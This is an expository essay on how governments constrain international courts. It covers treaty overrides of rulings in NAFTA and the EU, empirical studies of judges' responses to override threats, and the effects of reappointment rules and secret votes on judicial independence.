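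In July 2001 the Free Trade Commission, a body of cabinet-level officials from the three countries, stated in a note that the phrase required nothing beyond customary international law. Under the agreement, the Commission's interpretations bind the tribunals. The tribunal in *Loewen*, a Canadian funeral company's claim against the United States, followed the note in 2003 and said that any contrary views of earlier tribunals "must be disregarded".

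The override was quick partly because only three governments had to agree. It probably also helped that investors had brought claims against all three of them. A generous reading benefited private companies, which had no vote in the Commission. At the WTO, by contrast, a ruling against one member usually benefits another member, which can vote against overriding it.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the note was legitimate. In 2002 the tribunal in *Pope & Talbot* said that if it had to choose, it would call the note an amendment rather than an interpretation. The difference matters because amending a treaty normally requires domestic approval, while officials can issue an interpretation on their own. Robert Jennings, a former president of the International Court of Justice, said the intervention violated "the most elementary rules of due process of justice". His complaint has some force in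 *Loewen*, which was already under way when the Commission acted. The United States therefore helped to rewrite the standard that arbitrators would apply to its own conduct.

Ginsburg is more sympathetic to the governments. He thinks they will be reluctant to give tribunals any authority without a way to correct the results. Both concerns seem reasonable, and a treaty could address Jennings's by applying new interpretations only to later cases.

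### Pensions and affirmative action

The best-known override in the EU began with the principle of equal pay for men and women. In *Bilka* (1986), the European court held that employer pensions counted as pay. Two months later the governments passed a directive that gave pension schemes until 1993 to comply and allowed them to delay equal pension ages. But in *Barber* (1990), the court in effect overruled the directive by holding that different pension ages for men and women broke the treaty.

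The judges tried to limit the cost by restricting claims for the period before the judgment, but their wording was vague. A man who worked for one employer from 1970 to 2000 could claim equal treatment for his whole pension under the most generous reading. Under the strictest, he could claim nothing, because he had joined the scheme before the judgment.

Governments feared enormous costs, so they added a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty, which they were then negotiating. It limited equal treatment to pension benefits earned through work after 17 May 1990, the date of the judgment, except for people who had already begun a claim. The man in the example would get equal treatment only for his last ten years of work.

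According to Garrett and his co-authors, the judges gave way on this point but not on all related points. In *Ten Oever* (1993), they adopted the protocol's reading before it came into force. The next year, in *Vroege* and *Fisscher*, they held that the protocol didn't cover the right to join a pension scheme, which women could claim back to 1976. They limited the effect of these rulings by requiring the women to pay the missing contributions and by letting governments keep national time limits on claims.

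Garrett and colleagues think the pension cases show that governments can restrain the court when a ruling is costly for all of them. Alter gives the episode less weight, because the protocol limited only the ruling's retrospective effect and left equal pension ages in place. Both are describing the same outcome, in which the governments made the ruling much cheaper without reversing its main principle.

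After the court's ruling in *Kalanke* undermined a German affirmative action programme, the governments also used the Amsterdam Treaty to add Article 141(4), which explicitly allows such programmes. Alter, citing a list by Damian Chalmers, instead describes the response as a correction to the directive that the court had applied. On either account, the governments changed the rule that had caused the problem but not the court's powers.

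### What counts as an override?

Chalmers found only four examples of EU governments changing the law to counteract a ruling, while Larsson discusses ten. The counts differ partly because scholars mean different things by an override, and Larsson proposes two definitions to clear this up.

A political override is a change in legislation or a treaty that materially alters a ruling's practical effect. A constitutional override goes further by challenging and revising the court's mandate. The *Barber* and *Kalanke* rulings led to political overrides under this definition.

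*Grogan* is harder to classify. The court held that abortion was a service under EU law, and the governments responded with a protocol under which nothing in the treaties affected Ireland's constitutional ban. Larsson thinks one could call this a constitutional override, because it limited the reach of EU law on one subject in one country. Alter points out, however, that abortion remained a service under EU law.

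Larsson looked for overrides more systematically, using a dataset of rulings from 1997 to 2008. In 27 cases, the court ruled for deeper integration even though governments holding at least 30% of the votes in the Council, where national ministers vote on EU laws, had argued against it. Seven of these rulings led to an override, all through directives.

| Ruling | What the court decided | What the directive did | How Larsson classifies it |
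|---|---|---|---|
| *Grzelczyk* | Students from other member states could claim certain public support | Let states refuse such support to students without permanent residence | Nullification |
| *Bidar* | Extended similar rights to student support in the UK | Applied the same exception | Nullification |
| *Watts* | Patients could seek hospital care abroad and have the full cost reimbursed | Capped reimbursement at the cost of care at home and let governments consider their budgets | Nullification, though he calls it a hard case |
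| *Laval* | Limited what unions could demand from foreign firms that post workers abroad | Replaced "minimum rates of pay" with "remuneration", which made it easier to demand higher wages | Modification |
| *Kreil* | Germany could not exclude women from the military so broadly | Exempted armed forces from new rules on age discrimination | Insulation of a neighbouring area |
| *SECAP* | Italy could not automatically reject very low bids for public works | Gave more weight to social and environmental concerns when choosing bids | Insulation, less clearly |
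| *Ninni-Orasche* | Even a very short job could give someone the rights of an EU worker | Generally required a year's work, with an exception for people who lost their jobs involuntarily | Left people in her position worse off than before the ruling |

The last case fits the model's prediction that an override can do more than restore the old law. Before the ruling, national authorities could grant worker status to someone with a very short job if they thought the case deserved it. After the override, a person in Ninni-Orasche's position could not get it. The governments that took part in the case hadn't objected to giving worker status for short jobs. They disagreed about when unemployment counts as voluntary.

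Seven out of 27 is about a quarter, but we shouldn't treat this as the usual rate, because Larsson chose the rulings that governments had resisted most. He notes that a lower cut-off might have revealed more overrides. Governments with 30% of the votes are far from the qualified majority that an override requires, so each of these overrides also needed votes from governments that had stayed silent or supported the court in the original case. We can't tell how many of them had changed their minds, because most governments don't take part in most cases.

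Some of the overrides also affected rulings based on the treaties, which in theory only a treaty change could reverse. Larsson argues that the court accepts such overrides, because it often reads a treaty differently once there is legislation on the subject. The judges didn't strike down the new directives that came before them. But governments can't count on this, because in *Barber*, one of the pension cases, the judges set aside the governments' directive.

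None of the seven was a constitutional override, even though governments in most of the 27 cases had objected to how far EU law reached. This is reassuring for the court's independence, because in each case the judges kept their jobs and jurisdiction, and the governments changed a policy through a procedure that the treaties allow. Gareth Davies argues that this "is not true override", since legislators are just correcting legislation after learning what it means. Alter similarly reports that judges see it as normal for legislatures to write laws and courts to interpret them. However, a judge who cares about the policy may still dislike losing, and could rule more cautiously to avoid it.

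### Why rulings need allies

In *Can member states override the Court of Justice of the EU?* (2020), Larsson explains that governments leave most controversial rulings alone because France, Germany, the United Kingdom or a broad group of smaller states has supported almost all of them. The UK tended to support rulings that favoured free markets over national regulation, and many eastern European governments did the same after joining in 2004. France, and often Germany, supported rulings that moved social policy to the European level.

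The court's rulings on posted workers, including *Laval*, show how long such support can last. The UK and many eastern members backed the court, while most other governments opposed it. France, Germany, Sweden and others did not gather enough votes to change the directive until 2018, at least ten years after *Laval*.

Larsson expects Brexit to change which rulings are safe, because governments that used to oppose the UK now face one fewer large opponent in the Council. Likewise, in the nine-state example, only the state at 1 protected the ruling at 3 under unanimity after the elections. If that state leaves the treaty, the remaining eight, which all want a stricter reading, can unanimously replace the ruling.

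## Do judges rule differently when governments threaten to overrule or weaken the court?

If governments never overrule a court, its judges may be free to rule as they see fit, or they may be avoiding rulings that governments would overrule. Political scientists try to distinguish between these explanations by testing whether judges rule differently on questions where governments have signalled opposition.

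Most of this research is about the EU Court of Justice, because governments there often tell the judges what they want before the ruling.

### Reading governments' preferences from their arguments

When a national court isn't sure what EU law means, it can refer the question to the EU court. The member states and the European Commission, the EU's executive, have two months to send the judges written arguments, known as observations. In many cases an Advocate General, who works at the court but has no vote, then publishes an opinion on how the judges should answer. The judges reply in a single judgment, without publishing their votes or any dissents.

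Researchers read the observations, record which side each government took on each legal question, and compare the balance of governments with the ruling. This comparison alone wouldn't show that governments influenced the ruling, because they may tend to oppose legally weak claims that would have failed anyway, so researchers use the Advocate General's opinion as a stand-in for the legal merits.

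Suppose Advocates General recommend more European integration on 200 questions. On 100 of them, no government objects, and the judges follow the recommendation 85 times. On the other 100, several governments object, and the judges follow it 65 times. The studies test for a gap like this, which is 20 percentage points.

Fear of governments or the strength of their arguments could explain the gap. A finance ministry may know that a particular ruling would wreck a pension system, and its lawyers may have spotted a clause that everyone else missed. The Advocate General sees the governments' arguments before writing her opinion, so a strong legal point should already have influenced her, but pressure may have too. If she softens her opinion to suit the governments and the judges follow it, the effect of that pressure would not show up in the results.

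Observations are also an incomplete record of what governments want. König and Eschenwecker note in *The European Court of Justice and legal European integration* that the most common number of governments to file in a case is one, typically that of the country where the case began. Large states file more often, partly because their national courts refer more cases. A government that files nothing may be content with any answer, or it may not have noticed the case. Governments that do file may exaggerate, for example by asking for more than they need in the hope of a compromise.

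A hostile observation from one government is weak evidence that an override is coming, because an override takes many votes. It is better evidence that the government might disobey the ruling, particularly when the case concerns its own law.

### The argument over the EU court

In *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints*, Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla (2008) used EU court rulings from 1987 to 1997 to test whether judges responded to the risk that governments would jointly override a ruling and to the risk that a government would refuse to comply. They concluded that governments' preferences had a systematic and substantively important effect on the court's decisions.

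Stone Sweet and Brunell (2012), in *The European Court of Justice, State Noncompliance, and the Politics of Override*, analysed the same data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argued that the threat of override wasn't credible because governments could rarely assemble the votes. They also thought that disobedience tended to give judges more chances to rule, since people can sue a government that breaks EU law.

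This disagreement reflects two theories of European integration. Intergovernmentalists think national governments control how far integration goes, while neofunctionalists think it reinforces itself as businesses, national judges and EU institutions take more disputes to the European level. Stone Sweet and Brunell thought the data favoured neofunctionalism "in a landslide". Carrubba and his co-authors replied in *Understanding the Role of the European Court of Justice in European Integration* (2012) that this misread both their theory and the evidence. They tested the neofunctionalist hypotheses again and found no support for them.

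The two teams drew very different conclusions from the same rulings, which is a reason for caution about both. But they disagree partly about how likely an override has to be before a judge should worry about it, and a small calculation helps with that question.

Suppose a bold ruling is worth 10 to the judges if it survives and nothing if governments override it, while a cautious ruling is safe and worth 6. If p is the probability of an override, the bold ruling is worth 10 × (1 − p) on average, so the judges should choose it if p is below 40%. They rule boldly if they put the risk at 30%, but switch to the cautious ruling if several hostile observations persuade them that the risk is 50%.

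If Stone Sweet and Brunell are right, though, the risk is usually far smaller. With a risk of one in fifty, the bold ruling is worth 9.8 on average, so the judges would choose the cautious ruling only if it were worth more than that to them. A remote threat can therefore change a ruling only when the judges value the two options almost equally.

### What uncertainty does to judges

Larsson and Naurin (2016), in *Judicial Independence and Political Uncertainty*, drop the override model's assumption that judges know how governments will react. They argue that cautious judges will look for signs of an override and sometimes misread them.

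In the example above, judges who think the risk of an override is 50% always rule cautiously. If their estimate is right, half of those rulings give governments a concession that they could not have forced. Judges who rule boldly when the risk is 30% are overridden three times in ten. Uncertainty can therefore lead the same court to be needlessly cautious in some cases and overridden in others.

Larsson and Naurin's data cover 84% of the cases in which national courts referred questions of law between 1997 and 2008. For each legal issue, they recorded whether governments, the Advocate General and the judges favoured more European integration or the preservation of national sovereignty. They found that the court's rulings correlated strongly with governments' positions, even after accounting for legal merit. Larsson and Naurin think this is consistent with judges responding to the threat of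 override, though they call that threat "a fairly blunt mechanism" for balancing a court's independence against its accountability.

This is better evidence than a correlation that doesn't account for the law, but it depends on how well the Advocate General's opinion reflects the legal merits of a case. Advocates General differ in outlook, and the court tends to assign politically sensitive cases to those from states with moderate preferences. Since a 2003 reform, the court has also been able to decide cases without an opinion. Advocates General wrote one in nearly every case in the 1990s, but in only about 60% by 2010.

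A further test is whether opposition from governments matters more to judges when a qualified majority can change the law than when a change needs unanimity. It should if judges respond to the risk of an override, but the voting rule should make little difference if they respond to good arguments. A stronger response to large states would be harder to interpret, because those states have more votes but may also have better lawyers.

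Larsson's thesis, *Minoritarian Activism* (2016), adds evidence that the judges try to persuade governments as well as placate them. He and his co-authors argue that the court cites its earlier judgments to convince reluctant governments that a ruling is valid. A judge who thought only votes mattered would have little reason to do this. But judges who fear an override may also have reason to persuade, because a government that accepts the legal reasoning may be less inclined to seek one.

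### Governments or expert advisers?

König and Eschenwecker think earlier research paid too much attention to governments. They studied over 5,000 legal questions from more than 2,000 rulings between 1995 and 2011, and treated the Commission and the Advocate General as separate sources of influence.

König and Eschenwecker examined how much a ruling settles for later cases. Suppose a court must decide whether a ten-week job makes someone a worker under EU law. It could rule that any job of ten weeks or more is enough, which tells national judges how to decide similar cases. Or it could tell them to consider all the circumstances, which leaves most of those cases open. König and Eschenwecker call the first ruling a broad disposition and the second a narrow one.

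A conventional statistical model estimates which way a signal pushes the ruling. The study's model also estimates how widely rulings spread, so it can detect a signal that makes the judges more definite in either direction. On average, a broad ruling was at least 2.5 times as likely when the Commission or the Advocate General also sent a strong signal as when only governments did. The strength of governments' signals made a statistically significant but only marginal difference.

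The court followed its expert advisers when they favoured less integration as well as when they favoured more. This counts against the view that the judges simply want as much integration as they can get away with. It fits better with the view that they lack information and look for it where they expect good legal analysis.

The total influence of governments could be considerably larger than the marginal effect König and Eschenwecker report, because their method estimates only the governments' direct effect on the judges. The Commission appears to adjust its own positions to what governments want, a possibility their model includes. If six governments persuade the Commission to soften its argument and the judges then follow the Commission, the method attributes that influence to the Commission. Governments could also influence the judges through the Advocate General, who sees what they have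 written. König and Eschenwecker don't claim to have measured causal effects in a strict sense.

### When governments disagree with each other

The override model predicts that judges are freer when governments are divided. Hermansen and Šadl (*Judicious judging*, 2022) tested a version of this prediction on all 880 references about the free movement of people that reached the EU court between 1963 and 2017. They looked at how many judges heard each case and how widely the ruling applied.

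As support for European integration became more varied within and between the member states, the court used larger panels and issued narrower rulings. But when more governments took part in a case, the rulings became broader. Hermansen and Šadl interpret participation as a sign that governments want the law clarified. When an issue attracted a lot of attention and divided governments, the two effects on the breadth of the ruling cancelled out.

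Their explanation is that governments must coordinate to override a ruling but not to disobey it, so even when they are too divided to replace a ruling, each can still ignore it. Judges may also fear that a sweeping answer to a divisive question will make them look partisan and damage their authority with the public and national courts.

Time could explain some of this, since the court settled many of the large questions about free movement over those 54 years and later cases may have needed only narrower answers. The finding also comes from one area of law, which the public cares about more than, say, customs classification. Still, it is evidence against the idea that divisions among member states protect a court in every respect. Those divisions can keep a ruling from being overturned and still make judges more careful in later cases.

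Studies that record only who won can miss restraint shown through narrow wording. In *Kreil*, the case about women in the German military, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom all argued for national control. The Advocate General pointed to particular clauses of German law that broke EU rules. The judges also ruled against Germany, but they objected more loosely to the general exclusion of women from armed posts, which left room for narrower restrictions. A count of wins and losses would record a defeat for the three governments and miss this possible concession. The judges may instead have been deciding no more than the case required, as judges often prefer to do.

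Marek Safjan, Poland's judge at the court from 2009 to 2024, told Garner and Kipp in *The Independence of the European Courts at Risk?* that he had never observed a decision "made under political pressure rather than based on substantive arguments". A former judge has a reason to say so, and people don't always notice what influences them. But he readily conceded that political context affects how judges think. He said the attacks on courts in Poland and Hungary made the EU's judges more activist, because the judges put more weight on the principles under threat.

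If he is right, government hostility can also make judges bolder. A study that averages over all governments would then understate how much judges react to politics, because the cases where they retreat and those where they push back would partly cancel out.

### Pressure on the court in Strasbourg

Governments have much less chance of formally overriding the European Court of Human Rights, because every member state must ratify a change to its treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights. They have instead relied on joint declarations, slow compliance and talk of leaving.

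One source of conflict was prisoners' right to vote. In *Hirst* (2005), the court held that the United Kingdom could not take the vote away from all convicted prisoners. The House of Commons voted by 234 to 22 in February 2011 to keep the ban. In April 2012, the UK hosted a conference in Brighton, where the member states agreed to add the principles of subsidiarity and the margin of appreciation to the Convention's preamble. Subsidiarity means that national authorities have the main responsibility for protecting rights, and the margin of appreciation is the leeway the court gives them. The amendment, Protocol 15, took effect in August 2021.

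The month after Brighton, the court ruled on prisoners' votes again in *Scoppola v Italy (No. 3)*. The British government had joined the case to ask the judges to abandon *Hirst*. The judges refused, but they upheld Italy's ban, which depended on the seriousness of the crime and spared people with short sentences. A smaller panel of the court had ruled against Italy the year before. The UK eventually made only minor changes, such as letting prisoners vote while on temporary release. The governments that supervise compliance accepted these changes and closed the *Hirst* case in 2018.

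Denmark led the next attempt, mainly because it objected to rulings that made it harder to deport foreign criminals. Its draft of the 2018 Copenhagen Declaration would have given governments a larger collective role in commenting on the court's case law. After the court and human rights groups criticized the draft, the governments adopted a milder text that reaffirmed the court's independence.

*Backlash and Judicial Restraint* (Stiansen and Voeten, 2020) finds that the court became more restrained towards established democracies that criticised it. One would expect this if the judges feared losing the support of the states that the system most depends on. A government with a poor human rights record can also threaten to leave, but its departure would damage the court's reputation less.

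Another explanation is that the court has changed how it reviews national decisions. If a national court has carefully weighed the rights at stake under the Convention, the Strasbourg judges now say they need strong reasons to substitute their own view. Courts in established democracies are more likely to do this well, so those states would benefit even if the judges did not fear them. But the judges developed this approach while the same democracies were demanding more deference, so the change may itself be partly a response to pressure.

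### Retreat or revision?

In *Walking Back Human Rights in Europe?* (2020), Laurence Helfer and Voeten examined whether the court was reducing protection for rights. Its most senior panel, the Grand Chamber, had never openly overturned an earlier judgment in a government's favour. They therefore searched every separate opinion in Grand Chamber cases from 1999 to 2018 for dissents complaining that the majority had quietly abandoned earlier case law to the government's benefit. Such complaints became significantly more common in the second half of the period.

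Alec Stone Sweet, Wayne Sandholtz and Mads Andenas objected in *Dissenting Opinions and Rights Protection in the European Court* (2021) that dissents are a poor guide to what the majority has done. Judges who lose a vote have a reason to describe the ruling as a break with the past, and a few judges who dissent often can raise the count. But dissenters heard the deliberations and know the case law well, and their complaints show that some judges believed the court was retreating. Establishing whether it was would require comparing the majority judgments with earlier ones.

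Even that comparison can leave the motive unclear. In *Vinter* (2013), the Grand Chamber held that British law was too unclear about whether prisoners serving whole-life sentences could ever ask for release. The English Court of Appeal replied the next year that the law was clear, and that ministers had to use their power of release in line with the Convention. In *Hutchinson* (2017), the Grand Chamber accepted this by 14 votes to 3. One could call that a retreat, since the statute had not changed, and the Portuguese judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque dissented strongly. But a judge with no fear of the British government could also reasonably have voted with the majority, because the court had objected to a lack of clarity and a senior national court had since provided some clarification.

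The way the court interprets the Convention makes it harder to tell whether judges are yielding to pressure. The court reads rights in light of present-day conditions, including how member states treat an issue. If thirty governments tighten their rules on deportation, the judges may sincerely conclude that European standards have moved. Under the general law of treaties, judges must also take account of later agreements between the parties about what a treaty means. A joint declaration can therefore be both a threat and a legitimate legal argument.

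Governments have since made such statements more often. In May 2025 the leaders of Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland published an open letter on migration. They argued that the court had sometimes stretched the Convention too far and wanted more freedom to expel foreigners who commit crimes. At the time, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland were defending cases before the Grand Chamber about migrants who had crossed from Belarus. Alain Berset, the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, replied that debate was healthy but politicising the court was not.

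By December 2025 the group had grown to 27 of the 46 member states, which signed a statement along similar lines. Ministers from across the membership also agreed to prepare a political declaration on migration and the Convention for their meeting in Chișinău in May 2026. Amending the Convention would need the agreement of all 46 states, so the effect of this pressure depends mostly on whether judges choose to respond to it.

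Researchers could test this by following the same judges over time. If judges fear a government's threats, those who used to rule against it should begin to side with it after a threat, on the issues it complained about and in cases where national courts did no better than before. If they have sincerely changed their view of the law, they should apply the new view to every state, including those that made no threat. If individual judges vote as they always did but the court's rulings change, the more likely cause is that governments have chosen different judges.

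## Do rules on appointing and reappointing judges affect how they decide?

Governments can influence a court by choosing judges who already agree with them, or by giving sitting judges a reason to please them. Either way, judges will tend to vote for the states that appointed them, so counting votes doesn't show which is happening. The difference matters when designing a court, because a ban on second terms would remove a judge's reason to please her government but wouldn't stop the government from choosing an ally.

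### The judicial trilemma

To punish a judge for a vote, a government has to know how she voted and have something to withhold from her. Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack built a theory of court design on this point. They start with three things that states may want from a court:

- independence;
- accountability, meaning that governments can consider a judge's record and refuse her another term;
- transparency, meaning that outsiders can see how each judge voted.

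In "The Judicial Trilemma", Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argue that a court can fully achieve at most two of three goals, which are judicial independence, accountability to states, and transparency about how each judge votes. Suppose a judge whose term ends next year hears a complaint against her own government. If the court publishes her vote and the government decides whether to renominate her, she may lose her job for ruling against it. Keeping her vote secret would protect her, as would limiting judges to one term.

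| Court | Can judges serve another term? | Does the court publish individual votes? | What the design gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Court of Justice | Yes, after six years | No | Transparency |
| European Court of Human Rights before 2010 | Yes, after six years | Yes | Some independence |
| European Court of Human Rights since 2010 | No, one term of nine years | Yes | Accountability |
| International Court of Justice | Yes, after nine years | Yes | Some independence |

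The EU court's rules on reappointment and dissents date from negotiations in 1951. The Belgian delegate, Fernand Muûls, objected that renewable six-year terms would leave judges at the mercy of ministers, and asked for nine years. The other delegates kept six years and rejected a Dutch suggestion to let judges publish dissents. In 1995 the court told governments that it would not object to longer terms without reappointment, but they kept renewable six-year terms. The legal scholar Joseph Weiler has called reappointment a scandal, and thinks governments would have to abolish it before judges could safely publish dissents.

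At the International Court of Justice, a newly elected judge won't need governments' votes again for nine years, which relieves some of the pressure to please them. But governments can remember unpopular rulings when they next vote. In 1966 the court threw out a case that Ethiopia and Liberia had brought over South Africa's rule in South West Africa, now Namibia. The judges were evenly divided, and the court's president, Percy Spender of Australia, cast the deciding vote. The ruling caused so much anger that Spender did not stand for re-election. Australia instead nominated Kenneth Bailey, a distinguished lawyer who had helped draft the UN Charter, but other states rejected him.

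Dunoff and Pollack interviewed thirteen serving and six former judges between 2012 and 2016, at these three courts and the WTO's Appellate Body. All seven serving Strasbourg judges they spoke to supported the ban on second terms. Several added that it did not remove the pressure entirely, because many of their colleagues were fairly young and would want jobs at home afterwards. Alter, however, reports that the international judges she interviewed weren't very worried about what they would do next. Many were close to retirement or saw the job as a short professional experience.

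Interviews like these are useful for learning which risks judges notice and how they protect themselves. They can't establish that anyone changed a vote, since a judge who had done so would have good reason not to mention it. Dunoff and Pollack claim that the combination of renewable terms and public votes creates a standing threat. They don't claim that judges in this position have given in, or that their interviewees are representative.

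### What happened when Strasbourg banned second terms

Judges on the European Court of Human Rights originally served renewable nine-year terms, which the court's founders copied from the International Court of Justice. A reform agreed in 1994 cut the term to six years. Rudolf Bernhardt warned soon afterwards that governments might refuse to renominate judges whose rulings they disliked. In 1997 the Bulgarian judge, Gotchev, joined a unanimous ruling against Bulgaria over the detention of a former prime minister. The following year his government declined to renominate him.

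The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that the ruling was the reason. Alter points out that international judges often leave after one term for reasons unrelated to their rulings. Seats rotate between countries, and new leaders like to choose their own judge. She concludes that judges rarely if ever lose their posts over their rulings, and that fear of doing so is unlikely to influence how they decide.

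Protocol 14, an amendment to the European Convention on Human Rights, made it possible to test whether the prospect of reappointment affects how judges vote. In 2010 it replaced renewable six-year terms with single nine-year terms, and the ban on second terms applied immediately to judges already on the court. An ally whom a government had chosen in 2007 was still on the court in 2011, but she no longer needed its nomination. The ban should have reduced favouritism if judges favoured their governments partly to win another term, but made no difference if they did so only because governments had picked like-minded people.

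Strasbourg is a good place to look for such a change because judges there hear cases against the state that nominated them, alongside colleagues nominated by other states. Suppose that before the reform, the colleagues find a violation in 80% of these cases and the national judges in 65%. After the reform, the colleagues' rate is still 80%, but the national judges' rate is 75%, so the gap has shrunk from 15 percentage points to 5. A general change in the law wouldn't explain this, because it would have affected both groups.

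Øyvind Stiansen studied the reform and found that ending reappointment itself significantly reduced judges' tendency to favour the states that had nominated them. This is the best evidence that a rule about terms can change votes, and it counts against Alter's view that judges don't think about reappointment when they decide. But it comes from one reform at one court. The Council of Europe, the court's parent organisation, also set up a panel in 2010 to screen candidates, which may have made later judges more independent from the start, though it can't account for a change among judges already in office.

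Research on judges' separate opinions points to the same conclusion. In these opinions, judges explain why they disagree with the majority or would have reasoned differently. *Judicial independence and impartiality* (Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy, 2023) found that judges wrote more of them after the ban on second terms. More of the opinions criticised the state that had appointed the judge, and fewer defended it. Judges with single terms were also more likely to treat a violation as a systemic problem and to advise their own states on how to fix it.

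Evidence from the United States is similar. Almost all state supreme courts there have renewable terms, according to Hermansen and Naurin in *Holding Judges To Account*. Larsson and colleagues cite several studies in which state judges who wanted to keep their seats changed their decisions, at least in high-profile cases. The comparison with international courts is loose, because voters rather than diplomats often decide whether state judges stay on.

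Stiansen, in *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights*, raises the possibility that governments will reward loyal judges with other posts despite the ban on reappointment. His results suggest that the prospect of another post influences judges less than the prospect of reappointment to the same court, or at least didn't fully replace it. That seems plausible, because a government can't promise a future job as reliably as it can renominate a judge, and it may lose power before her term ends.

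### How often a national judge decides the case

A judge can favour her government without changing the result. On a panel of seven, a state that wins by six votes to one would have won without its own judge's vote. If it wins by four to three and its judge is in the majority, her vote may have changed the result.

Erik Voeten looked for cases at the European Court of Human Rights in which a state's own judge changed the outcome. Alter summarises a 2004 version of his study, which covered 5,010 rulings. The judges disagreed in about 800 of them, and a state won by a single vote with its own judge in the majority in only 31. After allowing for other influences on judges' votes, Voeten identified 11 cases in which a state probably escaped a finding against it because of its judge, about one in 450 of all rulings and fewer than 2% of those in which the judges disagreed. Alter adds that the 11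 cases were not especially important.

Larsson and colleagues report that, in the version Voeten published in 2008, judges were still less likely to find a violation by the state that had nominated them. Otherwise, they did not seem to vote mainly in line with that state's interests, for example by favouring its allies.

The small number of decisive votes is good news for people who bring complaints, but it probably understates national judges' influence. A judge who knows the local law may persuade two colleagues during deliberations, so that the state wins by more than one vote, or she may soften the wording of a ruling that her government loses. A count of one-vote wins would miss both. The figures are compatible with Stiansen's finding that reappointment affected individual judges, because he measured favouritism rather than how often it decided a case.

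Governments can have more influence through the general outlook of the judges they choose. Voeten's *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments* used dissents to place Strasbourg judges on a scale, and found that they differed mainly in how willing they were to expand the court's reach. Neither their legal traditions nor their countries' human rights records explained the differences. Larsson and colleagues report that Voeten also found that countries hoping to join the European Union seem to have chosen relatively activist judges to show their commitment to human rights. Those governments were using appointments to make a promise credible, much as other governments do by creating a court. More recently, some governments critical of the court have begun to appoint more restrained judges, while others have continued to choose activists.

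### Do secret votes protect judges?

According to the trilemma, the EU court's judges can have renewable terms and still be independent because their votes are secret. In *Are Judges on Per Curiam Courts Ideological?*, Cheruvu (2024) tested this by studying the judge-rapporteur, a member of the panel whom the court's President chooses as soon as a case arrives. The rapporteur collects the material and drafts the judgment, while the other judges, who have their own cases to write, often know less about the facts. If a government can influence the court through its judge, it should have the best chance when that judge is the rapporteur.

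Cheruvu used data on 5,434 legal issues in 3,719 cases from 1960 to 1994. The court was 20.5 percentage points more likely to rule for the party that brought the case when the rapporteur's own government filed a written observation in that party's favour. The difference fell to 7.4 points after controlling for the Advocate General's opinion, the Commission's position, other governments' observations and several features of the case and judge. Each further observation from another government was associated with a change of about 2.7 points, so the court seems to have been more responsive to the rapporteur's government than to others.

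The influence is still modest next to that of the Advocate General, whose support made a difference of 59 points. In one case in the data, Elida Gibbs, a maker of toiletries, won a tax dispute with the British authorities even though the governments of all three judges' home countries had sided with the authorities. The judges came from Greece, Italy and Germany, and the Greek judge was the rapporteur.

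Rapporteurs may favour their governments out of conviction or because they want another term. To find out which, Cheruvu looked at what happened after elections. When socialists replace a conservative government, a conservative judge from that country should stop agreeing with the government's observations if she was voting from conviction, but should try to please the socialists if she wants another term. Cheruvu found no clear sign that rapporteurs favoured new governments of a different party, and concluded that ideology mattered more than career concerns and that secret votes protected judges from retaliation.

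The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. In the simplest analysis, rapporteurs became less favourable to their governments after a change of party. But once Cheruvu accounted for the Advocate General's opinion, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and with the full set of case controls the estimates before and after a change of party were very similar. There were also too few cases with new governments to measure the effect precisely. Rapporteurs may therefore have agreed with new governments about as often as with the old ones, which would fit a desire for reappointment. It would also fit Cheruvu's alternative suggestion that a country's interests stay much the same whichever party governs. For example, a Greek judge and successive Greek governments might all be concerned about Greek farmers.

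Most research treats renewable terms as a way for governments to control judges' behavior. Hermansen and Naurin argue in *Shaping the bench* that governments also use them to choose judges for the future, based on how a judge thinks and how much influence she is likely to have. A government might decline to reappoint a judge because it dislikes her outlook, just as it might have rejected her the first time, without wanting to punish her for anything.

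Using data on every potential reappointment to the EU court, *Shaping the Bench* finds that judges' ideology and influence both affected governments' choices. Secret votes did not stop governments from dropping judges whose ideology differed from theirs. Yet most judges who could stay did, because governments want an effective judge on the court. Being chosen by colleagues for influential positions within the court helped high performers win another term, but positions assigned without such selection did not have this effect.

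Hermansen and Naurin challenge the belief that renewable terms weaken independence, arguing that governments indirectly rely on the opinion of a judge's peers. A judge who wants another term can improve her chances by impressing her colleagues. But governments also consider ideology, so a judge who knows this has a reason to keep her disagreements with her government quiet, especially in the judgments she writes. Even without published votes, a government can learn what its judge thinks from the judgments for which she was rapporteur, her speeches and her earlier career. The trilemma may therefore overstate how much secrecy protects judges, though Stiansen's findings support its claim about renewable terms when votes are public.

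### Choosing judges in the first place

At eight of the 24 courts that Larsson and colleagues compared, the number of judges equals or is proportional to the number of member states. A judge at one of these courts mainly needs her own government's approval. But that government gains little control over the court, because one judge among 28 has much less influence than one among three, and the others may come from governments with quite different views. The court can reduce her influence further if it decides cases in small panels and its president chooses who sits on them. Nobody seems to have tested whether presidents use this power to isolate judges with extreme views.

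Every court with a global membership has fewer seats than members, so candidates need support from many governments. This favours people with moderate views and gives governments a reason to nominate them. The voting rule affects how moderate they have to be. If governments elect a judge by simple majority, a candidate can win even if nearly half of them object. If they choose by consensus, all of them have to accept her, and they may question her closely about particular legal issues before agreeing, as they came to do at the WTO.

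Judges may also feel loyal to whoever chose them, even if they can't be reappointed. The strongest evidence comes from arbitration, where a party can pick an arbitrator who is already sympathetic to it. Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev ran an experiment to separate the effect of that choice from loyalty, and found that arbitrators still leaned towards the party that had appointed them. Judges whom a state appoints for a single case at the International Court of Justice or the Inter-American Court of Human Rights also strongly tend to favour that state. A ban on second terms would not remove this loyalty, but involving more governments in each appointment might weaken it, because no single government could claim the judge as its own.

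Rules on who can be nominated also affect some decisions. Since 2004, governments have had to include at least one woman among their three candidates for the Strasbourg court. Larsson and colleagues cite Voeten's finding that female judges there decide discrimination cases differently from male judges, but not other cases. Some governments have tried to get around the rule by nominating women with weaker qualifications than the man they wanted.

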